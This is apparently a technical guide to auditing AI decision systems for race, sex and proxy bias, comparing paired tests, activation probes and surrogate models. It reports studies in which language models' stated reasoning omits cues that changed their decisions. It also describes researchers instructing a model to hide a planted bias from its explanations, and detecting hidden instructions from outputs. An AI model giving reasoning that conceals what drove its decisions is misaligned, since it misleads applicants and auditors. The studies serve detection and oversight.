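Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or sex changed, and found no mention of either in the model's stated reasoning. One pair of résumés described a military IT specialist. The stated reason for accepting the Black woman was that her government experience was transferable, and one stated reason for rejecting the white man was that his experience was mainly in government.

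A résumé can still reveal race after names are removed. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymised résumés about an alumni group at either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one nearby (Georgetown or Emory). The open-weight models favoured résumés that listed the historically Black colleges. The colleges also differ in prestige and other ways, so this result alone doesn't show that the models were responding to race. Karvonen and Marks got stronger evidence by finding a direction in the models' activations that distinguished Black from white people in unrelated examples. Neutralising it removed most of the gap. This check requires access to the model's internals, so a deployer who can see only inputs and outputs can't run it.

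### Having a program propose the cues

In all these studies, people chose the cues. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the whole process, including the choice of what to vary:

1. **Propose cues.** The program sorts the applications into 10 clusters and takes three from each. A language model reads these 30 and suggests attributes that might sway a decision, without seeing any of the target model's answers.
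2. **Write the pairs.** A second language model rewrites each application twice, once with the attribute and once without it or with its opposite. A third checks a sample of the pairs for other changes, and the program drops any cue for which fewer than 75% of the pairs are clean enough.
3. **Test in stages.** The first stage uses about 200 applications, and each later stage doubles the number. McNemar's test, with a Bonferroni correction, requires much stronger evidence at the early stages than at the end. The program stops testing a cue once the evidence is strong enough, or once the cue has less than a 1% chance of ever reaching significance. This saves about a third of the cost.
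4. **Check the stated reasoning.** Another language model reads the explanations for the decisions that flipped. If more than 30% of them cite the attribute as a reason, the program sets the cue aside, because the aim is to find influences that the explanations omit. It also makes a similar check on the original applications before testing starts.

The researchers applied the program to seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B). The models decided on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The program found 52 significant effects, ranging from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points, that the models' reasoning mostly left out. The table shows how many models had each effect and by how many percentage points it raised the acceptance rate.

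| What raised acceptance | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 | 3 models, 2.6 to 6.0 |
| Being Black or from another minority | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 | 4 models, 2.6 to 5.8 |
| Belonging to a minority religion | None reported | 1 model, 3.7 | None reported |
| Writing fluent English | None reported | 3 models, 2.1 to 4.8 | None reported |
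| Writing formally | None reported | 2 models, 3.3 to 4.4 | None reported |
| Speaking Spanish | 1 model, 4.0 | None reported | None reported |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured the minority. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for bias, but they have no direct evidence. But Tan and colleagues found that models favoured résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men in Singapore. An auditor should therefore use a test that can detect bias in either direction. The lender's specification treats both as violations.

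In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected the application that described him as Caucasian, calling the income suspiciously high, and approved the one that described him as African American, calling the income strong.

The last three rows of the table are the new findings. A human auditor working from a list of protected attributes would probably not have tested writing style or Spanish, though both could serve as proxies for ethnicity or national origin. The calculation used for low debt in the last section also gives the effect of such a cue on the gap between groups. If mentioning Spanish raises an applicant's chance of acceptance by 4 percentage points, and 60% of Hispanic applicants but 10% of others mention it, the cue adds about 2 points to the gap.

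A cue can affect the model's decisions even when the result is "none reported". In one résumé test, English proficiency changed acceptance by 21.5 points, but the program excluded it because 79% of the explanations cited it. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported effects in admissions, largely because its reasoning mentioned so many of the attributes, including race as a contribution to diversity. A lender cares whether race affects its decisions, whether or not the model's stated reasoning mentions race, so it should keep the paired tests and drop the filter on stated reasoning.

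Arcuschin and colleagues report that a third of the 52 effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, even though all of them passed a strict test. This is probably because they calculated the intervals with the Agresti–Caffo method, which treats the two versions as independent samples and so ignores the precision gained by pairing. The p-values from McNemar's test are the better guide.

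The estimated sizes are less certain. With 1,600 pairs, a flip rate of 20% and a significance threshold of 0.001, the program has at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is 4.6 points or more. It will miss many 3-point effects, and will tend to overestimate those it detects, because effects that small pass the threshold only when random error inflates the estimate.

As a check, the researchers planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by telling it to favour or reject certain applicants. In 40 cases they also told it to hide the bias in its reasoning, and the program detected 34. The program correctly set aside all 40 biases that they had told the model to state openly. But they had told the model always to approve or reject the applicants in question, so the planted biases were probably much easier to detect than a natural bias of 3 points.

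The whole study cost about $5,000 in model fees. For 1,000 applications and 100 cues, the researchers estimate $80 to $200 to prepare the pairs and $10 to $350 to test each model, which most lenders could easily afford.

### Edits that change more than intended

A paired test can mislead if the two inputs differ in more than the feature being tested. The program's quality check removed 42% of proposed cues, and 65% of those for hiring. To test the prestige of a candidate's university, for example, the rewriting model replaced a bachelor's degree from Harvard with a two-year degree from a community college, which also changed the level of the degree. To make candidates seem older, it added jobs from twenty years ago, which also gave them more experience. An employer that wants to test for age bias needs a cue that doesn't change the candidate's experience, such as a first name that was popular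 in a particular decade.

Some confounded pairs will have passed the check. One of the researchers independently rated 75 pairs on a five-point scale, and 80% of the ratings were within one point of the language model's. That is reasonable agreement, but when a cue produces a finding, an auditor should still read a sample of the pairs for that cue.

Even a clean edit can change more than one thing the model might respond to. Adding Spanish to a résumé may suggest the applicant's ethnic background, but it also adds a skill. In a separate test on Gemma 3 12B, Arcuschin and colleagues wrote three sets of pairs from scratch. Adding Spanish raised acceptance by 0.7 to 2.6 points, while adding basic office software raised it by 1.2 to 2.2. That model may have treated Spanish as just another skill.

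The researchers tried to separate the two meanings by comparing languages. In 200 pairs for each of four models, Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points. French and German changed it by −2.5 to 2.0 points, and Mandarin by 0 to 5.5. This suggests that the models were responding partly to ethnicity, but none of the effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Comparisons like this are worth planning from the start, with enough pairs to tell the two meanings apart.

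### Whether anyone can change only race

People often describe a name swap as a test of what would have happened if the same applicant had been of a different race. The law uses similar language. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, quoted in a Phenomenal World essay (2019), a US court said that the central question in an employment case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same.

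Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this is the wrong model of discrimination. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can vary signs of race, such as skin colour or a name, but objects that race is more than its signs. Slavery, segregation and immigration law created the racial categories that Americans use, and those categories affect what the other facts about a person mean. It may therefore be impossible for two people to be identical except for race.

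The alumni groups illustrate the problem. If a Black graduate of Howard had been white, that person might have gone to Georgetown, or to Howard as one of its few white students, and in either case more than race would have changed. Kohler-Hausmann also argues that calling a decision discriminatory is partly a moral judgement, which requires a view of what is fair as well as a comparison of outcomes.

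The usual reply is that such experiments change how the decision-maker perceives a person's race, not the race itself. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) describe this as the predominant view among researchers, who commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment. If that is correct, these studies could establish or discredit a claim of discrimination in court. Another reply is that race is a bundle of components that can be varied separately. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race* finds both replies inadequate, along with the option of giving up counterfactual methods.

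An auditor can accept most of Kohler-Hausmann's argument and still run the test, because a language model receives a string of text, and replacing one name with another is a well-defined change to that string. If acceptance then rises by 2.4 points, the name affects the output, regardless of which theory of race is correct.

The objection limits what the auditor can conclude. The 2.4 points measure the effect of the name, and the full effect of race on the model's decisions could be larger or smaller. Even if swapping names has no effect, the model may still respond to colleges, addresses or gaps in employment. By keeping the college the same, the auditor also leaves out any effect of race that comes through the college. That is right only if the specification lists the college as an allowed factor, which no experiment on the model can determine.

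### Combinations nobody thought to vary

The program can test only the cues that a language model lists after reading 30 applications, and it varies them one at a time. Testing combinations quickly increases the number of tests, since 20 cues form 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, and each extra test makes the Bonferroni threshold stricter.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee removing all of a feature's influence, because they adjust one input at a time. An auditor using their method could miss a proxy formed by two inputs together. Suppose half of group A and half of group B rent their homes, and half of each group live in the north. In A, the renters live in the north and the owners in the south, while in B the reverse is true. Neither input alone helps predict a person's group, but together they identify everyone's group. The method would change nothing here, because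 each input already has the same distribution in both groups.

Changing the address alone would not produce a clear result either. If the model favours A, moving a renter from north to south makes the applicant look like a member of B and lowers the score, while moving an owner from north to south raises it. With equal numbers of renters and owners, the flips would cancel out and McNemar's test would show no effect. The auditor might still notice that changing the address flips far more decisions than a neutral edit does, which is a good reason to analyse renters and owners separately.

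Averages can hide real interactions in the same way. In Hansen and Loftus's simulated hiring data, being older raised the chance of an interview for one gender and lowered it for the other. An auditor who changed everyone's age and looked only at the average effect could conclude that age hardly mattered.

An auditor can look for combinations of cues in two ways that take relatively few queries. The first is to change many cues at once, for example by giving a résumé all the languages, hobbies and affiliations typical of another group. If the decisions change, the auditor can restore the cues in batches to find out which ones matter. The second is to set every cue at random in several versions of each application, then use a regression to estimate the effects of all 20 cues from one set of queries. The regression can also test the combinations that seem most plausible. Neither method is likely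 to find a rule that applies only under some rare condition.

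## Probing for the feature without access to activations

A paired input test can find only the cues that someone thinks to change. An auditor using a probe needs no list of cues, but must record the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes, and search them for the forbidden feature itself. A deployer with black-box access therefore cannot run an ordinary probe or the checks that make one trustworthy. Substitutes exist, but they are hard to judge without knowing what an ordinary probe can show.

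### How an ordinary probe works

Suppose the lender's vendor uses a neural network and lets the auditor read its activations.

1. Run 5,000 applicants of known race through the model, and save the 512 activations that each one produces at a chosen layer.
2. Leave the model unchanged, and use 3,500 of the applicants to train a simple classifier that predicts race from the 512 numbers. It is usually linear, meaning that it multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results.
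3. Measure the classifier's AUC on the other 1,500 applicants. No one may appear in both sets, which takes care in a hospital where patients have several scans each.
4. Train the same kind of classifier on a baseline, such as the raw inputs or the activations of an untrained network.

The raw-input baseline matters because the inputs already carry information about race. If a linear classifier predicts race with an AUC of 0.80 from both the raw inputs and the activations, the model may only be preserving that information. If the AUC rises to 0.95 on the activations, training has made race easier for a linear classifier to detect.

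A flexible probe can also learn things that the model never computed. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, such as noun and verb. As a control, it also assigned each distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can get these tags right only by memorising which tag goes with each word. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high accuracy on the real task reveals little about ELMo.

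Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised the flexible probe's selectivity from 4.5 points to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy. Selectivity can also change which layer looks most informative. ELMo's first layer gave a linear probe slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 points against 31.4).

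*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the control more loosely, as random labels on inputs. That version catches fewer problems when the inputs are people. If the auditor shuffles race among applicants, even a very flexible probe can't predict the shuffled labels of people it has never seen. A score well above chance would point to a mistake, such as the same person appearing in both the training and test sets. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports a control of this kind on three artificial tasks. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the baseline, while probes trained on the true labels were almost perfect on two of the tasks.

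To reproduce Hewitt and Liang's control, the auditor would have to assign random labels by something that many applicants share, such as one label for each postcode. If the probe learns these labels almost as well as it learns race, the model's outputs may reveal only the postcode, and the probe itself may have learned how postcode relates to race.

Low selectivity is a reason to doubt a probe's result, but it doesn't prove the result wrong. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe. It scored 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although it had been the most selective in the paper's other tests. The paper questions the assumption that a model's representations can't help with a random task. If the representations identify each word clearly, a probe can easily learn any label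 attached to that word.

### What a removal experiment adds

Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the model encodes the feature. To test whether a model uses what it encodes, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, deleted information from BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, edited the activations to remove the directions the probe relied on, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they passed the edited activations to the rest of BERT and counted how often it still predicted the right word.

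| Property removed | Probe accuracy | Correct words before removal | Correct words after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

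BERT encodes where phrases begin and end, but removing that information did not hurt its predictions. Across the six properties the researchers tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt predictions. The effect of removal depended on the task, however. For the results in the table, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%.

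The random directions in the last column help distinguish use of the property from general damage. They matter most when many directions are removed. For one detailed grammatical property, Elazar and colleagues had to remove 738 directions, and accuracy fell to 7.1%. Removing 738 random directions instead lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the damage was unrelated to grammar.

A second control checks whether the deletion also removed information that merely correlates with the property. The researchers gave the model the correct label for the deleted property and retrained its last step. For part of speech, accuracy recovered fully. A lender would need this check because deleting race from the activations could also delete information about income. If accuracy did not recover when the model was given race again, the deletion probably removed information the lender could legitimately use.

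### Race in medical scans

Medical imaging offers the most thorough evidence on the difference between encoding a feature and using it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, which radiologists generally consider impossible. The AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. The obvious explanations predicted race much less accurately, with an AUC of 0.55 for body-mass index alone and 0.65 for a combination of age, sex, disease and body type. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), a linear probe on a chest X-ray model also did better than three experienced radiologists at identifying demographic attributes from 480 scans.

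A model can sometimes predict race from a scan that doesn't show race itself. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex accurately but race less accurately, and the race predictions transferred poorly between hospitals. These predictions seemed to come from other characteristics that differed between the racial groups in the data.

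Researchers trained these networks to predict race, so the results show that scans contain information about race, but a network trained to detect disease might ignore it. Gichoya and colleagues had also recovered race from the features of a disease model, and they warned that such models might rely on it. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) tested whether recovering race from a model's features is evidence that the model relies on it, by applying the same probe to networks that could not have learned a racial shortcut. The table gives the AUC for telling each group from the others.

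| Network that the researchers probed | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease model trained on all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease model trained on white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Network trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Features from the network trained only on photographs, not scans, predicted race about as well as the disease model's features did. An AUC of 0.78 is therefore no evidence that training on disease taught the model to recognise race. Training a network on disease, sex and race together raised the average AUC for race by about 0.17, so the ordinary disease model's features lacked much of the available information about race.

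Glocker and colleagues then looked for differences in diagnosis, using test sets in which the racial groups had similar ages and rates of disease. For scans with nothing wrong, the gaps largely disappeared. For fluid around the lungs, one gap remained. At the same cut-off, the model found 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in white patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the model used race, but they could not rule out a small effect because some of its scores were still associated with race.

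Researchers still disagree about whether models use the patient attributes they encode. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024) found that disease models encode age, race and sex across several kinds of image, and linked this encoding to performance gaps between groups. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly. They took embeddings of 230,697 X-rays from six models, removed one patient attribute at a time, and retrained a linear classifier for each of ten findings. A probe could read sex with an AUC of 0.94, but removing sex lowered the classifiers' AUC by less than 0.001. For race, the probe's AUC was 0.83 and the drop was 0.0015. For heart failure, the probe's AUC was only 0.77, but the drop was 0.018.

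The drop in diagnostic performance after removing an attribute depended mainly on how closely the attribute correlated with the finding in the data, which explained about half of the variation. How strongly the model encoded the attribute explained very little more. Removing race barely changed the gap in diagnostic AUC between racial groups, which went from 0.071 to 0.070. The gap must therefore have had another source, or have come through information that the linear removal missed.

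Medical models may still use demographics. The retinal study by Ritvij Sharma described earlier also covered chest X-rays, and removing age and sex lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and disease. The model may use age as a shortcut, or ageing and disease may change the image in similar ways, so that deleting one deletes part of the other. To distinguish these explanations, Sharma paired each sick patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there was enough data, the same sex. Age no longer predicts disease within these pairs, so removing it should lower accuracy only if ageing and disease overlap in the image. The drop in accuracy disappeared in every case, to within the test's resolution of 0.005. This points to shortcuts, although the result for the smallest dataset rests on only 79 pairs.

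### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe can mislead as badly as a successful one, because the activations may still reveal the feature. In the earlier example, only renting and address together reveal a person's group. If a model has one activation for each, every linear probe has an AUC of 0.5, but a probe that can combine the two nonlinearly identifies everyone's group.

In real models, a small neural network can still detect a feature after it has been removed from the embeddings. After Sharma removed age and sex from the retinal embeddings, linear probes did no better than chance. But on the larger dataset, a small neural network could still identify patients over 60 from RETFound's embeddings with an AUC of about 0.72, the same as before the removal. In the chest X-ray study, Kim and colleagues found that such a network could still predict sex and race, with AUCs of 0.97 and 0.91.

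What a failed linear probe can rule out depends on what the model does after the probed layer. If the model only adds up the activations with fixed weights to produce a score, and no linear probe can beat a constant guess, the groups have the same average activations and therefore the same average score. Their approval rates can still differ. If both groups' scores are normally distributed around 0.50 and the cut-off is 0.60, the approval rate is 2.3% for a group with a standard deviation of 0.05 and 15.9% for a group with a standard deviation of 0.10. If more layers follow, they can combine activations in ways that a linear probe can't. Glocker and colleagues call a positive probe result a necessary condition for the model to be using the feature, but that holds only if the probe is at least as flexible as the rest of the model.

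The result also depends on the method and the test population. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) ran 13 detection methods on embeddings of chest X-rays from patients with the same diagnosis. On one dataset, an average of 6.6 methods flagged sex and 6.3 flagged race. Three of the methods flagged everything, so a positive result from those is uninformative. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the lungs before training a disease model. Cropping left the AUC for predicting race at 0.64 for patients from the hospital that supplied the training data, but lowered it from 0.62 to 0.59 for patients from elsewhere.

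### Reading embeddings and scores

The closest substitute for activations is an embedding supplied by the vendor. The auditor should first confirm that the embedding comes from the model that makes the decisions, because vendors often offer a separate embedding model. If it does come from the decision model, a positive probe shows that this model encodes the forbidden feature. A negative result from a flexible probe is reassuring only if all the case information that affects the decision passes through that embedding. Otherwise, information about the feature may reach the output by another route.

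A hospital or other deployer that buys embeddings and trains its own classifier on them controls the last step, so it can run the removal experiment itself, as both Sharma and Kim and colleagues did. The experiment then measures any loss of accuracy in the classifier the deployer actually uses.

Most deployers get only a score, which carries far less information than an embedding. In Sharma's smaller retinal dataset, a small neural network identified patients over 60 from RETFound's embeddings with an AUC of 0.90. The glaucoma score alone gave an AUC of 0.58 among healthy eyes. Predicting Z from a single score is a form of dependence test. A positive result is stronger than a positive probe in one way, because it shows that information predicting Z reached the output, though that information may have come from an allowed factor. A negative result does not rule out use of Z. For example, the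 bank that approved keen white applicants and reluctant Black ones would pass this test.

Probing works better when the model returns several outputs, because the auditor can train a probe on all of them together. For example, a chest X-ray model may return separate scores for 14 conditions, and a language model can return probabilities for many possible next tokens. The auditor can also ask a language model to guess the applicant's group, as the Singapore résumé study did. A correct guess shows that the model can infer the group when asked, but not that it does so while screening applicants. A refusal shows very little, because the vendor may have trained the model not to answer such questions.

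### Surrogates and open-weight relatives

An auditor who can collect enough scores can train a surrogate model to imitate them. The best-known version is *Distill-and-Compare* (2018), by Sarah Tan, Rich Caruana and colleagues. They trained a transparent model, which shows each input's contribution as a curve, on a vendor's risk scores. They then trained a second model of the same type on people's actual outcomes and compared the curves. If the surrogate's score rises with an input much faster than the real risk does, the vendor's model probably gives that input too much weight. They also devised a test for whether the auditor's data lack an input that the vendor uses, and concluded that the public COMPAS data probably lacked at least one.

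This comparison can miss a proxy that the lender forbids. In the first town example, address predicts default once the race column is gone, so both curves would show the same effect of address and the auditor would see nothing wrong. The lender should examine the surrogate's curve for address by itself.

A surrogate can show which inputs are enough to reproduce the scores, but probing its activations would be pointless, since two models can give identical outputs by different internal steps. If the surrogate relies heavily on postcode, the auditor should confirm this lead by changing the postcode in queries to the vendor's model. Overlapping inputs can stand in for one another, so a surrogate may use occupation where the vendor's model uses postcode. The two imitations of COMPAS described earlier were equally accurate but differed widely in the influence they gave to race.

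If the surrogate shows no sign of a proxy, the vendor's model may still use one in the decisions that the surrogate fails to reproduce. Suppose the surrogate matches 95% of the vendor's decisions and the two groups are equally large. If every mismatch were a member of group B whom the vendor refused and the surrogate would have approved, the surrogate would miss 10 percentage points of the gap in approval rates between the groups. The auditor should therefore test whether the mismatches vary with group membership.

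When a vendor has built its product on a public model, the auditor can probe that model instead. Kim and colleagues offer some support for this. They ranked 24 patient attributes by how much each mattered to six classifiers, and the rankings were nearly identical. But all six classifiers had learned from the same X-rays. The agreement suggests that the training data matter more than the choice of model, and an auditor rarely has the vendor's data.

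Further training, or fine-tuning, can also change how much a model relies on a feature. Sharma fine-tuned RETFound on a small dataset in which age and glaucoma were closely linked. Accuracy barely changed, but the correlation between glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On a larger dataset with a weaker link, the correlation rose only from 0.11 to 0.15. A negative result from probing the public model therefore doesn't rule out that the vendor's product relies on the feature. A positive result is more useful because it shows the auditor which feature to test for in the product.

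### Having someone else run the probe

If the contract allows it, the vendor or a third party that both sides trust can run the real probe. The auditor should also ask for a removal experiment, with counts of the decisions that changed after removing Z and after removing random directions. If removing Z changes many more decisions than removing random directions does, and the second control suggests that nothing else was removed with it, the result is evidence that the model uses Z. No other option here can provide that evidence.

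A vendor could easily produce a negative result by training a poor probe. To guard against this, the auditor can require the vendor to use the same procedure to probe for a feature that the model must encode, such as the size of the loan. If that probe fails, the failure to find race is not evidence that the model doesn't encode it. The auditor can also withhold the race labels of the test applicants, collect the probe's predictions and score them independently. A vendor that is willing to retrain its model could follow *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (2023), which varies how strongly a model encodes an attribute and checks whether the gaps between groups change with it.

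Even access to a model's internals does not guarantee an answer. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested such access on models with planted rules. When the models' explanations were missing or misleading, it improved predictions of their decisions by only 3 to 5 percentage points, and only with some tools.

### Classifying a whole model from its answers

A newer method classifies the model itself. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, start with models already known to have or lack the relevant property. They send the same queries to these models and the unknown one, and use a separate text model to convert each answer into an embedding. They measure the distance between each pair of models, averaged over the queries, and place the models on a map that preserves those distances. A standard classifier learns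 which regions of the map contain models with the property.

The researchers tried this on three auditing tasks:

| Question | Models in the collection | Most revealing queries |
|---|---|---|
| Did fine-tuning include sensitive data? | 100 versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, half of them trained partly on posts about politics and government | Questions about politics and government |
| Do hidden instructions bias the advice? | 100 configurations of Mistral Small, half with a sentence telling them to prefer natural, time-tested approaches | Neutral requests for recommendations |
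| Can the system read restricted documents? | 120 configurations of Ministral 8B, some with access to internal finance or personnel files | Questions about finance and personnel |

In the third task, with 80 labelled models, the error was close to zero after 10 queries that the method picked as informative, but still above 10% after about 20 queries that it picked as uninformative. Even queries on unrelated subjects did better than guessing in all three tasks.

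Helm and colleagues also derived a bound on how many queries an auditor needs. If the models differ in r separate ways, and at most a share ρ of queries reveals nothing about each difference, then the chance that m random queries are too uninformative to beat guessing is at most r × ρ^m. The estimate of r was 1 in all three tasks, so bringing that chance below 5% would take 5 queries if half are uninformative, or 29 if nine in ten are. The bound also has a second term that shrinks only with more labelled models. In simulations, extra queries could not make up for having too few labelled models.

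A lender's auditor could train 100 credit models, half of which use a known proxy for race, and use a classifier to see which half the vendor's model resembles. If it resembles the models that use the proxy, that would justify a closer look, starting with paired tests on the applications that best separated the two halves. If it resembles the others, that would show only that it doesn't behave like the proxy-using models in the collection. In each of the three experiments, all the models shared a base model, and the auditor was looking for a difference the researchers had planted. A real vendor's model would differ from the auditor's models in design, training data and much else, but the classifier would still assign it to one of the halves. The auditor should therefore first check that it lies close to at least some of the labelled models on the map.

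## Comparing the three methods on the same models

An auditor who runs a dependence test, a paired input test and a probe on the same model can easily get three conflicting results. Starting with models whose rules the auditor already knows helps show which result to believe.

### Four models with known rules

A lender has 10,000 applicants, half of them in group Z, which the law protects. A postcode flag marks 80% of group Z and 20% of the others. Half of all applicants have a high income, and income is unrelated to group or postcode. The lender's specification allows the model to use income but not postcode.

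- Model A approves everyone with a high income.
- Model B approves people with a high income only if their postcode is unflagged.
- Model C follows the same rule as A, but for different applicants: 40% of group Z and 60% of the others have a high income.
- Model D follows B's rule for a random 2% of applicants and A's rule for the rest.

B and D therefore use postcode as a proxy, though D rarely does. A and C don't use it at all.

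| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses postcode | No | Yes | No | For 2% of applicants |
| Approval rate, group Z | 50% | 10% | 40% | 49.2% |
| Approval rate, others | 50% | 40% | 60% | 49.8% |
| Selection-rate ratio | 1 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Gap among high-income applicants | 0 | 60 points | 0 | 1.2 points |
| Gap given both income and postcode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
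| Decisions that change when the flag is flipped | 0 | 50% | 0 | 1% |
| Balanced accuracy of predicting group from decision | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

B, for example, approves 500 of the 5,000 applicants in group Z, or 10%, because 2,500 of them have a high income and only 500 of those have an unflagged postcode. It approves 2,000 of the 5,000 applicants outside the group, or 40%. Among high-income applicants alone, the approval rates are 20% in group Z and 80% outside it. Flipping the postcode flag reverses the decision for all high-income applicants, who are half of the total, and for nobody else.

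The last row is the closest equivalent to a probe when the auditor sees only decisions. The auditor guesses that everyone the model refused belongs to group Z and everyone it approved does not. Balanced accuracy averages the share guessed correctly in each group, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For a single yes-or-no output, balanced accuracy always equals 0.5 plus half the gap in approval rates, so this probe adds no information beyond the selection rates.

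A probe on activations could reveal more, but it could also mislead. If A were a neural network that carried the postcode flag through its early layers and then ignored it, a probe on those layers would predict group membership with a balanced accuracy of 0.80, and would do equally well on B.

### Why C looks guilty and B can look innocent

C fails the four-fifths rule, and its decisions predict group membership better than chance. Both results are false alarms as evidence of proxy use, because C responds only to income. The error comes from leaving out a legitimate factor, as in the earlier example with debt. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) calls this omitted-variable bias. Comparing people with the same income removes the gap. If the lender had no record of income, the auditor could still flip the postcode flag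 and find that C's decisions stayed the same. That would rule out postcode as a proxy, but it would not justify the 20-point gap in approvals.

B shows the opposite error, included-variable bias. As in the town example, its 60-point gap disappears once the auditor treats the proxy as an allowed factor. Jung and colleagues note that controlling for the borrower's neighbourhood in an analysis of redlining would likewise hide the discrimination. They also quote the legal scholar Ian Ayres, who points out that in the *Griggs* case, comparing only applicants with the same education would have shrunk the racial gap in hiring, even though the diploma requirement was the practice at issue.

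To avoid having to choose between these errors, Jung and colleagues replace the list of allowed factors with a single estimate of risk:

1. Use all the available data, including group membership and possible proxies, to predict each applicant's chance of repaying.
2. Compare approval rates among people with the same predicted chance.
3. Calculate how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to affect both risk and decisions to explain the remaining gap.

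If income alone determines repayment, postcode gets no weight in the first step, and the second step shows B's full 60-point gap. In data on 2.2 million police stops in New York City, the method gave considerably larger estimates of racial disparities in searches for weapons than an ordinary regression that controlled for every recorded variable.

The method also avoids a false alarm that can arise when an auditor compares how often approved borrowers repay. Suppose a lender approves everyone with more than a 90% chance of repaying. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. Approved Black borrowers will repay more often, so the auditor could wrongly conclude that the lender held them to a higher threshold.

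Risk adjustment has two drawbacks for a lender. The lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and the method, like the outcome test for rankings, could pass a model that uses postcode to predict default accurately.

### A proxy that affects few people

Model D passes most tests. With 10,000 applicants, chance alone typically moves the gap in approval rates by about 1 percentage point, so a real gap of 0.6 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Detecting it at the lender's error rates would take more than 200,000 applicants per group.

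Comparing high-income applicants works much better here. D refuses about 40 of them in group Z and 10 outside it, a difference that would almost never arise by chance. But the comparison works only because income explains every other decision in the example. In a real model, dozens of other factors would add noise. D would also pass the lender's specification, since its gap of 1.2 points is well within the 3-point limit. A limit on the average gap allows a serious wrong to a few people, so a lender that objects to any use of postcode needs to write that into the specification.

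A paired test suits this case best. About 1 pair in 100 will flip, always in favour of the unflagged postcode, so 300 pairs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one flip. If resubmitting an identical application always gives the same answer, one flip proves that postcode matters. If the answers vary at random, the auditor needs at least six flips in one direction and none in the other for significance at the 5% level. About 1,200 pairs would make that very likely.

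A paired test still covers only the cues the auditor changes. If the auditor had changed occupation instead of postcode, B would have shown no flips.

The auditor can also identify who lost out. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes setting every applicant's suspected proxies to the values typical of the favoured group and scoring everyone again, which takes two queries per decision. For B, this means removing every flag. The decision then changes for 2,500 people whom the model refused because of their postcode, of whom 2,000 are in group Z and 500 are not. A remedy that reviewed only refusals in group Z would leave out those 500.

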